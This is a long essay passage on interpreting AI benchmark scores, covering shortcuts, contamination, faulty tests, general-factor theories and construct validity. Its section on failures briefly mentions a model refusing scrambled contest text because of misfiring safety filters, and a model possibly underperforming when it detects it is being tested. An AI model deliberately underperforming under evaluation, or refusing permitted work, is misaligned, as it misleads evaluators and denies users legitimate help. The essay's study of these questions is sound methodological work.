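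A horse called Clever Hans showed psychologists that correct answers can come from a shortcut. Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and an official investigation found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later discovered that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that people made unknowingly when he reached the right number. When the questioner knew the answer and stayed in view, Hans would have tapped correctly whether he was doing arithmetic or reading faces. Pfungst distinguished the two explanations by testing Hans in conditions where they predicted different results.

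In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recommends the same approach for language models. Her group used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When three models from 2025 produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 gave a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. A model might not have used the rule it gave, but Mitchell reports that the rules almost always matched the grids, including the incorrect grids.

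Shortcuts can also mislead researchers who study people. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. The psychologists concluded that infants prefer those who help others. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the infants' preference changed. The first group objected to details of the new puppet show, but in 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories ran a replication and found no significant preference for the helper.

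Narrow training is a separate issue. Like Miller and Chomsky's restricted device, the system may really work out its answers, but only for one kind of problem. To detect this, the tester has to change the kind of problem.

Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis did this with analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the task is to make the matching change to pqrs. A 2023 paper had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models problems that used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, or one made of symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Those models are several generations old, so we can't infer from this how current ones would do. But the result shows that a high score on one kind of analogy does not establish a general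 ability to make analogies, even if every item is new.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Experimenters can also set a task in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several language models without giving any examples. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together based on how often they have occurred together, without regard to meaning. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper, and many people have since used it for language models in general.

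One experiment gave GPT-4o two prompts that listed pairs of letters that are very rare in English. The first asked for a story in ordinary English. The second described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The median share of rare pairs was 0.2 per cent in the English stories and 57 per cent in the others. If GPT-4o simply repeated whatever was in the prompt, the two shares would be similar.

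The translation tasks were harder. In one, the model had to apply about 17 rules for things such as tense, word order and family relationships, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers measured how closely each output resembled the answer key, with 1 for a perfect match. Over 50 attempts, the median score was 0.65 for a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally produced exactly the right translation.

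The model is very unlikely to have seen these translations before. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive phrases from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages, though they could not search the private data used to train GPT-4o. Copying the prompt or following common word patterns is also very unlikely to produce an exact translation. The results on an easier translation task are weaker evidence. All the models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were, but the same might be true of a system that copied scraps of the prompt.

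Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the models can sometimes form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, not that they understand or reason as people do. A few exact translations are enough to support this claim, but they would be poor evidence that a model can translate reliably, which would require a high success rate.

### Problems with no published answer

Contamination is much less plausible when nobody has published the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right area could typically solve one in a day or less, and most of the answers were numbers that nobody could guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with internet access and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

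Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers checked some of its apparent errors with the specialists, they found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle mistakes and that Astra was right.

Wrong answers from weaker models also help to show what the problems required. One problem is to adapt a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas, as we might expect from a system that finds the right paper but fails to adapt it. Astra got the right answer, so it must have done more than repeat the paper.

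Memory still contributed a great deal. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the research literature, and the models did nearly as well without the internet, so they must have memorised much of that literature. Some specialists had also used AI tools while preparing their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that an answer leaked that way. But leaks would have to be very common to explain 49 right answers out of 50. Narrow training is also a poor explanation, because the problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

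The problems behind Astra's score extend known methods to new cases, and each has a definite answer. The score is strong evidence that Astra can carry out this kind of calculation across most of theoretical physics, but not that it can choose a good problem or construct a new theory. In the researchers' experience, current agents (models that can use tools) are bad at choosing problems and at switching to an easier question when the original one proves too hard. The researchers admit that they have not measured this.

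Proofs of open problems leave even less room for recall. Chandra and colleagues mention two such problems that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can. The other asks whether a random network can contain an endless connected path exactly at the density where such paths first become possible. The agents could not have memorised these proofs, because nobody had found them before. Mathematicians or a computer can also check each step, so nobody has to trust an answer key.

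A single proof is therefore very strong evidence against recall, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds, because failed attempts are seldom reported. Success may also be limited to certain fields. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of the kind that had succeeded in mathematics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

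### When a capable system fails

A system can also score low for reasons other than lacking the capacity. Suppose we send our fresh multiplication problems in a file format that each system misreads four times out of five. The calculating system now gets 18 per cent right and the recalling system gets 2 per cent. A right answer is still nine times as likely from the calculating system, so it is as informative as before. But a wrong answer is now almost useless as evidence, because the calculating system gives one 82 per cent of the time and the recalling system 98 per cent of the time. If we started with even odds, one wrong answer would leave a 46 per cent chance that we have the calculating system, compared with 10 per cent if the file were readable.

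Someone who saw a score of 18 per cent and didn't know about the file format would probably conclude that the system could not multiply. A low score shows that a capacity is missing only if we have reason to think that a system with the capacity would have done better under the same conditions.

Ansari and colleagues found that faulty tests explained most of the low scores they examined in physics. They asked physicists to check 308 cases, from six benchmarks, in which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently gone wrong. The question or the official answer was defective in 194 cases, and a correct answer was marked wrong in another 95. For example, one marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Only 19 errors were the model's own. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the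 model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the physicists removed the faulty questions.

The new score isn't strictly comparable with the old one, because it covers only 116 of the 202 questions. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists also checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They would have missed any wrong answer that a faulty answer key marked correct, so their corrections were more likely to raise a score than to lower it. Even so, the original score was clearly a poor guide to how well the model could do physics.

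Some of the real errors were not mistakes in physics either. One question asked for the sum of three numbers that the model had to work out from diagrams. On all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead.

Other failures depend on the form of the answer. Researchers who tested models on GSM1k marked a reply wrong if it did not match the format of the examples, even when the number was correct. Golikov and colleagues counted any reply that reached the maximum length as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 missed one of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems because it repeatedly reached its output limit, but solved it in the run without internet access.

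A model may also refuse to answer. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent of its accuracy, on average, on the disguised contest problems, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the text as an attempt to get round them. Golsefid found that the accuracy of four older or smaller models fell sharply when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the arithmetic problem. A model that follows an instruction to ignore part of a problem may still be able to solve it. A model may also do worse than it could because it detects that it is being tested.

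Comparing models with people is unfair if they get different help. Earlier researchers had reported that language models were worse than people at sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the people had received instructions and a lot of training, while the models had to continue the sentences without either. When he gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the people's training, they did better than the people had.

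The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should put both under similar constraints. For example, image classifiers often give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to us. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture doesn't show anything. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such a picture, the guesses were much better than chance, so the machine's answers were less strange than they had seemed.

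Developmental psychologists have argued about similar cases for decades. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not realise the toy still exists. Many later psychologists have argued that these babies do know this, but forget about the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which treating people as the standard can bias judgements about language models. One is to overlook obstacles, such as the wording of a question, that make a model fail despite having the relevant ability. The other is to dismiss a success because the model's method differs from ours. The second warning applies to ConceptARC, where models received each puzzle as an array of numbers that stood for colours. Some of their rules used the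 numbers in ways no person looking at the coloured grid would think of. Such a rule is worse than a person's if it fails on further puzzles that the person's rule would solve, but not simply because it is different.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question giving models exams written for people. They would like more tests designed around difficulties peculiar to language models. Such tests might give a better picture of what a model can do, but would make it harder to compare models with people.

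### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and ten need 1,023. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew, even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain level of complexity.

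Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later said had started as a joke. He argued that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. He also pointed out that the researchers had marked models as failing some versions of a river-crossing puzzle that had no solution. When he asked models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, they wrote one.

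The complaint about the river puzzle is right, but the output limit explains only some of the failures on the disc puzzle. The limit was 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. If each move takes about ten tokens, the full solution for 12 discs fits within the limit and the solution for 13 does not, but the models were already failing at ten discs. They may have used some of their tokens on reasoning, though probably not enough to explain every failure.

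Occasional slips could also explain some low scores. If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, it will list a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 88 per cent of the time with seven discs, 36 per cent of the time with ten, and less than 2 per cent of the time with twelve. Its score would collapse even though it made each move as reliably as before, because longer solutions give it more chances to slip.

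Slips and output limits cannot easily explain another of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable version of the river puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of the river puzzle beyond its smallest version. If so, the model's success with the Tower of Hanoi may have depended heavily on practice with that puzzle. The same doubt applies to Lawsen's evidence, because writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and the models could have recalled the solution.

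## Do scores that rise and fall together show a common capacity?

One high score can have many explanations, so psychologists have usually looked for a capacity in the pattern of many scores. Children who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number puzzles and memory tests. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) described these positive correlations as the one well-established fact about intelligence tests. The correlations vary in size but appear across very different tasks and many populations.

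### Spearman's general factor

Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single quantity explains the correlations. In his theory, each score depends on a general factor, now called g, which is the same in every test a person takes, and on a specific factor that matters only for that test. A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on g. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so if vocabulary has a loading of 0.9 and arithmetic 0.8, they correlate at 0.72.

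This theory can be checked with any four tests. If it is right, multiplying the correlation between two of the tests by the correlation between the other two should give the same result however the tests are paired, because the result is always the product of the same four loadings. Spearman looked for this pattern in real scores and thought he had found it.

Spearman was sometimes careful about what the pattern meant. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes the transcript of a 1931 meeting on school examinations, where he said that g meant "a score-factor and nothing more". He denied that it was the same thing as intelligence. He had once said that g seemed to measure mental energy, but now preferred to say only that it behaved as if it did, or as if it measured a power, like horsepower. He said that g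 mattered a great deal in reasoning and learning Latin, and very little in telling one musical tone from another.

In the same speech, however, he said that training cannot increase a person's g any more than it can make them taller. This claim treats g as something in the person, and MacCorquodale and Meehl later objected to treating a summary of the data as a hidden cause in this way.

### Thomson's independent elements

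The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards that the same correlations could arise without any general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. He left open what the bonds were, but suggested that they might include inherited genes, pieces of information and habits of thought.

Suppose there are 100 elements. People differ in the strength of each one, and somebody who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the elements it uses. Test A uses a random 60 and test B a random 50. On average 60 per cent of B's elements will also be in A, so the tests share about 30. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes:

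30 / √(60 × 50) ≈ 0.55

The two tests are clearly correlated, although each element contributes only a little to the scores. A third test, C, uses 40 elements, and a fourth, D, uses 20.

| Pair of tests | Elements shared (on average) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 24 | 0.49 |
| A and D | 12 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 20 | 0.45 |
| B and D | 10 | 0.32 |
| C and D | 8 | 0.28 |

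Spearman could explain every number in the last column with one general factor and loadings of 0.77, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.45, which are the square roots of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. His check also works, because the correlation of A and B times that of C and D is about 0.155, and the other two ways of pairing the tests also give about 0.155.

The match is only approximate in any one mind, because the overlaps depend on chance. Tests A and B will usually share between 25 and 35 elements, which gives a correlation between 0.46 and 0.64. With 10,000 elements in the same proportions, the range shrinks to between 0.54 and 0.56. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that Thomson's model can come as close as we like to the pattern a factor model predicts, so we can never tell from the correlations alone which model is right.

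Spearman complained in exasperation that his earlier critics had denied that his pattern occurred, while Thomson was now saying it was almost inevitable.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, sides with Spearman and argues that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces, each of them a little g because it can contribute to any test. The argument has some merit, because Thomson's model does contain a general quantity. If we add up a person's strength in all 100 elements, the total correlates with test A at 0.77, exactly the loading that Spearman's theory would give the test.

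But that quantity is a total, and two people can have the same total with strengths in quite different elements. A neuroscientist would not find a single thing in the brain that corresponds to it. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) reaches much the same conclusion, describing the two models as "statistically indistinguishable" but radically different in what they imply about the brain.

Even an experiment might not distinguish between the theories. Suppose that coaching on test A strengthens all 60 of the test's elements equally. Scores on tests B, C and D would then improve in the same proportions as if coaching had raised g. To tell the theories apart, we would need to change a few elements at a time and check whether some scores changed while others did not.

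Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to Thomson from two later defenders of g, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though a narrow test should use few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, although losing a random set of elements should harm nearly everything.

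The first two objections assume that we can tell by looking at a test how many elements it uses and which other tests share them. Thomson could deny this, but Tredoux complains that Thomson never defined the "richness" of a test separately from its results. If richness is only inferred from the correlations, it cannot explain them. The evidence from brain damage is harder for Thomson to answer, because it counts against elements scattered at random through the brain, though it is hardly what we would expect from a single general power either.

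*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests another way to separate the theories. Each person's expected scores on three tests can be plotted as a point in space. If one factor determined those scores, all the points would lie along a line, whereas Thomson's elements would scatter them in every direction. Real scores contain random error, which blurs the line. Spearman's specific factors would also push people off the line, and because he did not regard these factors as random, repeated testing would not average them out.

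### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which the correlations develop as children grow up. For example, a better memory helps a child find better strategies, which in turn help her use her memory more effectively. They compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes had cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, a statistician could extract a general factor for lakes, but a biologist would probably explain the pattern by how these things affect one another.

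Their model has 16 mental processes, such as memory or reasoning. Each grows quickly at first and then levels off. Left to itself, process i would stop at a limit Kᵢ, which depends on the child's biology. But every process also gets a small boost from the others, so that it finally reaches:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (the sum of the other fifteen levels)

If every limit is 3, every process ends up at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. If one child has a limit of 4 for memory and 3 for everything else, her memory reaches 13.14, and the higher memory limit also raises each of her other processes slightly, to 12.19.

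The researchers simulated 1,000 people in three ways. When the limits were unrelated and the processes did not help one another, the correlations were close to zero. When the limits were correlated at 0.5, as a believer in g might assume, the scores also correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were unrelated but the processes helped one another, the correlations were again about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. The pattern remained when some of the effects were harmful, as long as most were helpful.

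These simulations show that mutual help would be enough to produce the correlations, but not that this is what happens in children. The theory does fit a finding that is awkward for g, that tests in the first three years of life predict almost nothing about scores at eighteen. In the model, early differences depend mostly on how each process happens to start, which soon stops mattering. A defender of g could reply that tests for babies measure other things.

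The theory also implies that people can get the same high score for different reasons. One may have an exceptional memory, another a gift for language, and a third no particular weakness.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. One is that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. The other is that a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

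Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and found an average correlation of 0.73. They had hoped to find several of the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but a statistical model with those separate abilities did not fit the data. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components, a related way of summarising scores, and found that one component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation.

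*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) report similar results.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

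For people, the usual figure is between 40 and 60 per cent. The percentage describes how test-takers differ from one another and depends heavily on which ones are included, so a higher figure for models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people. The study with the highest figure also had only 19 models. It found one exception, with almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, but this may mean little because some of the study's correlations were based on as few as five models.

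Mixing small and large models can by itself produce a strong correlation between two tests. Suppose small models average 30 on each test and large ones average 70. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. If we pool equal numbers of small and large models, the correlation between the tests is 0.8. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated across children of different ages, because both increase as children grow.

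### How much of the factor is size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Ryan Kearns, examines how the scores of 4,395 openly available models correlate across 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, judging logical arguments and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

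Kearns measured size by the logarithm of the number of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Size accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in scores on the best-predicted task and 12 per cent on the worst-predicted. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained.

An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size accounted for a little under half of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then built a new statistical model that treats size as an influence on the factors and rescales the scores so that gains near the top of the range count for more. If guessing is ignored, an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent counts for nearly four times as much as one from 50 to 55. In this analysis,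 three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion created by differences in size.

The results do not support so strong a conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version that rescaled the scores but left size out, and its three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and including size hardly changed the split. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, so they could still have something in common.

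Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that model size doesn't fully explain why scores rise and fall together. Kearns set aside each task in turn and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it, using a relationship fitted to the weaker models. The average error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components of the other scores, and 1.16 using Kearns's own method. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but a model's other scores were clearly a much better guide than its size.

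Even if model size fully explained why scores rise together, we might still not know whether they reflect a common capacity. Making a model larger might improve one general capacity, many separate ones, or its memory for test questions, and any of these would raise scores together. Controlling for size could also remove the capacity we were looking for, just as controlling for age in children's scores would remove much of the effect of what they had learned.

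Language models are an unusual population. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 basic designs, so many of the models were closely related. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests. Models also change far more from one year to the next than people do from one generation to the next.

### Ability and difficulty from the same results

Factor analysis usually starts from each model's total on a test. Item response theory instead looks at individual questions, and estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

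p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

- p is the probability of a right answer.
- θ is the ability of the test-taker.
- b is the difficulty of the question.
- exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

If a system's ability is 2 and a question's difficulty is 1, the difference is 1, and the probability of a correct answer is p = 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent. On a question of difficulty 3, the same system has a 27 per cent chance. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50 per cent.

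Researchers estimate a system's ability (θ) and a question's difficulty (b) indirectly, by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that this defines ability and difficulty in terms of each other, since a question counts as difficult if systems fail it, and a system counts as able if it succeeds where others fail. The estimates also depend on which systems are in the table, although what a system can do should not depend on which others were tested.

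Part of this worry concerns only where the scale's zero is set. If zero is the average ability, adding five strong systems will lower every other system's ability estimate. But if the Rasch model is correct, the gaps between systems stay the same, just as the difference in height between two mountains doesn't depend on the sea level we measure from. The model can also be tested. If 20 systems answer 50 questions, it has to fit 1,000 results with only 69 adjustable numbers, and it may well fail.

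The more serious problem arises when questions are hard for different systems for different reasons. For example, suppose the recalling system has stored 347 × 286 from a set of published problems, but has not stored another three-digit problem. The two problems would be equally easy for calculating systems, but recalling systems would get the first right and the second wrong. Difficulty estimates from one group would not help predict the other group's results, and estimates from a mixed group would not describe either kind of system.

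As a remedy, Voudouris and colleagues propose the same rule they apply to their success curves, that researchers should say what makes a task difficult before anyone takes the test. Psychologists who study memory sometimes do this. In one kind of experiment, people try to remember a list while dealing with distracting material, and theory predicts that they will find it harder if the distractions are the same items in a different order.

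An evaluator might similarly propose that each extra digit makes a multiplication problem harder by the same amount. Suppose results on problems with up to four digits suggest a difficulty of b = n − 3, where n is the number of digits, and that a system's ability is 1. The formula then predicts 27 per cent success with five digits and 12 per cent with six. If the system gets 60 per cent of the six-digit problems right, the proposal is wrong. This test is informative because the formula sets the difficulty of six-digit problems without using anyone's results on them.

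### A cause or an average?

People often use "general factor" to mean both a cause of scores and a summary of them. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) separates the two meanings by comparing g, the general factor of intelligence, with a stock-market index. The Dow Jones average rises because share prices rise, but it does not cause them to rise. Similarly, a cost-of-living index includes the price of bread, so a rise in the index can't explain why bread became more expensive.

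If abilities strengthen one another, as van der Maas and colleagues suggest, or if Thomson was right, then g is an index of this kind. It would be pointless to search for a gene or brain region responsible for g, though there might be one for a component such as working memory. Thomson wrote in 1950 that his quarrel with the factor theorists would end if they admitted that a factor might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped this offer from the next edition of his book, a year later.

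The distinction affects how we should choose tests. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in coding, while another scores 60 and 80. Both average 70. If we add a second coding test and each model gets the same score as on the first, the averages become about 63 and 73. If both kinds of test measure one underlying cause, the new test gives us a better estimate of it, but if the average is an index, we have changed what it measures by giving more weight to coding.

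An index has no single correct set of tests. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* recommends choosing whatever best predicts the outcomes we care about, such as success at school or work, and accepts that this might mean counting the books a person owns. A count of books is sensible for prediction, though it would be absurd as a measurement of something in the person's head. The paper defends Boring's slogan because, if intelligence is an index, there is nothing further for the tests to measure.

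Some AI researchers look for common factors in benchmark scores without claiming that those factors are mental capacities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis, a method borrowed from psychology, to find what benchmarks have in common, but describes the analogy between models and people as mathematical, not cognitive. An average of benchmark scores may be a good guide to which model to buy, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to that average.

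### Did testers refine their tests in a circle?

Whichever view we take of g, the correlations come from tests that people designed and revised. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Gökhan Akbay calls this process "degenerate bootstrapping", arguing that people kept adjusting the definitions, the tests and the evidence for the tests to fit one another without making new discoveries.

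Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill chose questions for their 1937 intelligence test so that scores would follow a bell curve, though they admitted that intelligence itself might not. They compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". They also removed questions on which one sex did noticeably better than the other, and judged the new test partly by how well it agreed with Terman's old one.

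David Wechsler, who designed the main rival to Terman's test, pointed out that agreement with an old test supports a new one only if we already trust the old test. He also asked how teachers' judgements could validate a test that was supposed to improve on them. Akbay observes that Wechsler went on to use the same kinds of evidence himself. School grades are little better as evidence, because school examinations contain much the same material as the tests.

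Akbay accepts that crude instruments can improve in this way, as thermometers did. But thermometer makers had better and better theories of heat, which helped them separate its effects from those of air pressure. Akbay objects that intelligence testers never had a comparable theory to use in correcting their tests.

A defender of the tests can reply that the choice of questions explains the bell curve and why the sexes score equally, but not why scores on such different tasks correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues, who are not trying to defend g, say that the positive correlations do not depend on the exact nature of the task. A vocabulary test and a puzzle made of abstract shapes have little content in common, and people can write one without consulting the other.

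This reply is fairly good, but it is weaker because testers, including Boring, also used correlation to decide what counted as an intelligence test. They might have dropped a task as a bad test because it failed to correlate with the rest. Success at work is better evidence, since nobody's performance in a job depends on how a psychologist chose the questions. Test scores do predict it, but only weakly. Akbay puts the correlation at around 0.2, which means the scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in job performance.

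The reply also defends only the existence of the correlations, which Thomson and van der Maas accept, as Spearman did. Evidence from the brain might help decide between their explanations, provided researchers do more than look for whatever matches IQ. Akbay reports that people with the same IQ can differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of brain activity. This would be puzzling if g were a single physical quantity, but we would expect it if people can reach the same score in different ways.

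## What must be shown before a score counts as a measure of a capacity?

Correlations between scores are not enough to show what a test measures, because different causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists use "construct" for a property, such as reasoning ability, that testers infer from results because they can't observe it directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its users say it measures.

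Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how to establish that a score measures a capacity. Suppose a developer's new model gets 90 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, and the developer concludes that the model can reason. Three accounts of construct validity differ on what else the developer needs to show.

### A network of predictions

The idea of construct validity came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which met in the early 1950s to decide what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They thought it was needed only when no single outcome or set of tasks fully captures what the tester means to measure. An employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers, for example, only needs to know whether the puzzle predicts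 how well they work.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To help decide, they imagine that scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking. They also imagine that scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which would count against ambition.

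Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the connections must lead to something observable. A short description of behaviour often cannot capture that meaning. For example, psychologists had derived one personality scale from hospital patients diagnosed with "asocial and amoral" personality. Professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot somebody also scored high on it. Cronbach and Meehl thought that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed both results, but they doubted that anyone could find a brief description of behaviour to cover both groups.

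On this account, the developer has to say how reasoning relates to other abilities and then check whether that is true. The table gives two hypothetical sets of correlations across a group of models.

| Other benchmark | Prediction | If the theory is right | If everything correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second reasoning benchmark | strong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Holding information in mind | moderate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
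| Recognising emotions | none | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Agreement between two reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence that either one measures reasoning in particular if their scores correlate just as strongly with scores on every other benchmark.

Correlations can also put bounds on how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. If psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a puzzle that requires some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl would tentatively estimate that creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if a reasoning benchmark correlated at 0.8 with a test of factual knowledge, at least 64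 per cent of the variation in its scores would come from something other than reasoning. That assumes reasoning and knowledge are unrelated across models, which is doubtful because more training tends to improve both.

The main weakness of this account is that the networks have many gaps. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is only when they knew all the laws involving it. If two tests of the same construct fail to correlate, either test or the theory may be at fault, and the result does not show which. People who accept different networks will also disagree about what the same evidence shows. Someone who thinks, as Boghossian does, that reasoning requires taking the premises to justify the conclusion could accept every correlation in the table and still deny that the model reasons.

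### Justifying each step

Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane treated validity as a matter of whether each conclusion drawn from a score is justified, rather than as a property of the test itself. The same test can therefore support one conclusion but not another. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using a score in his account of validity.

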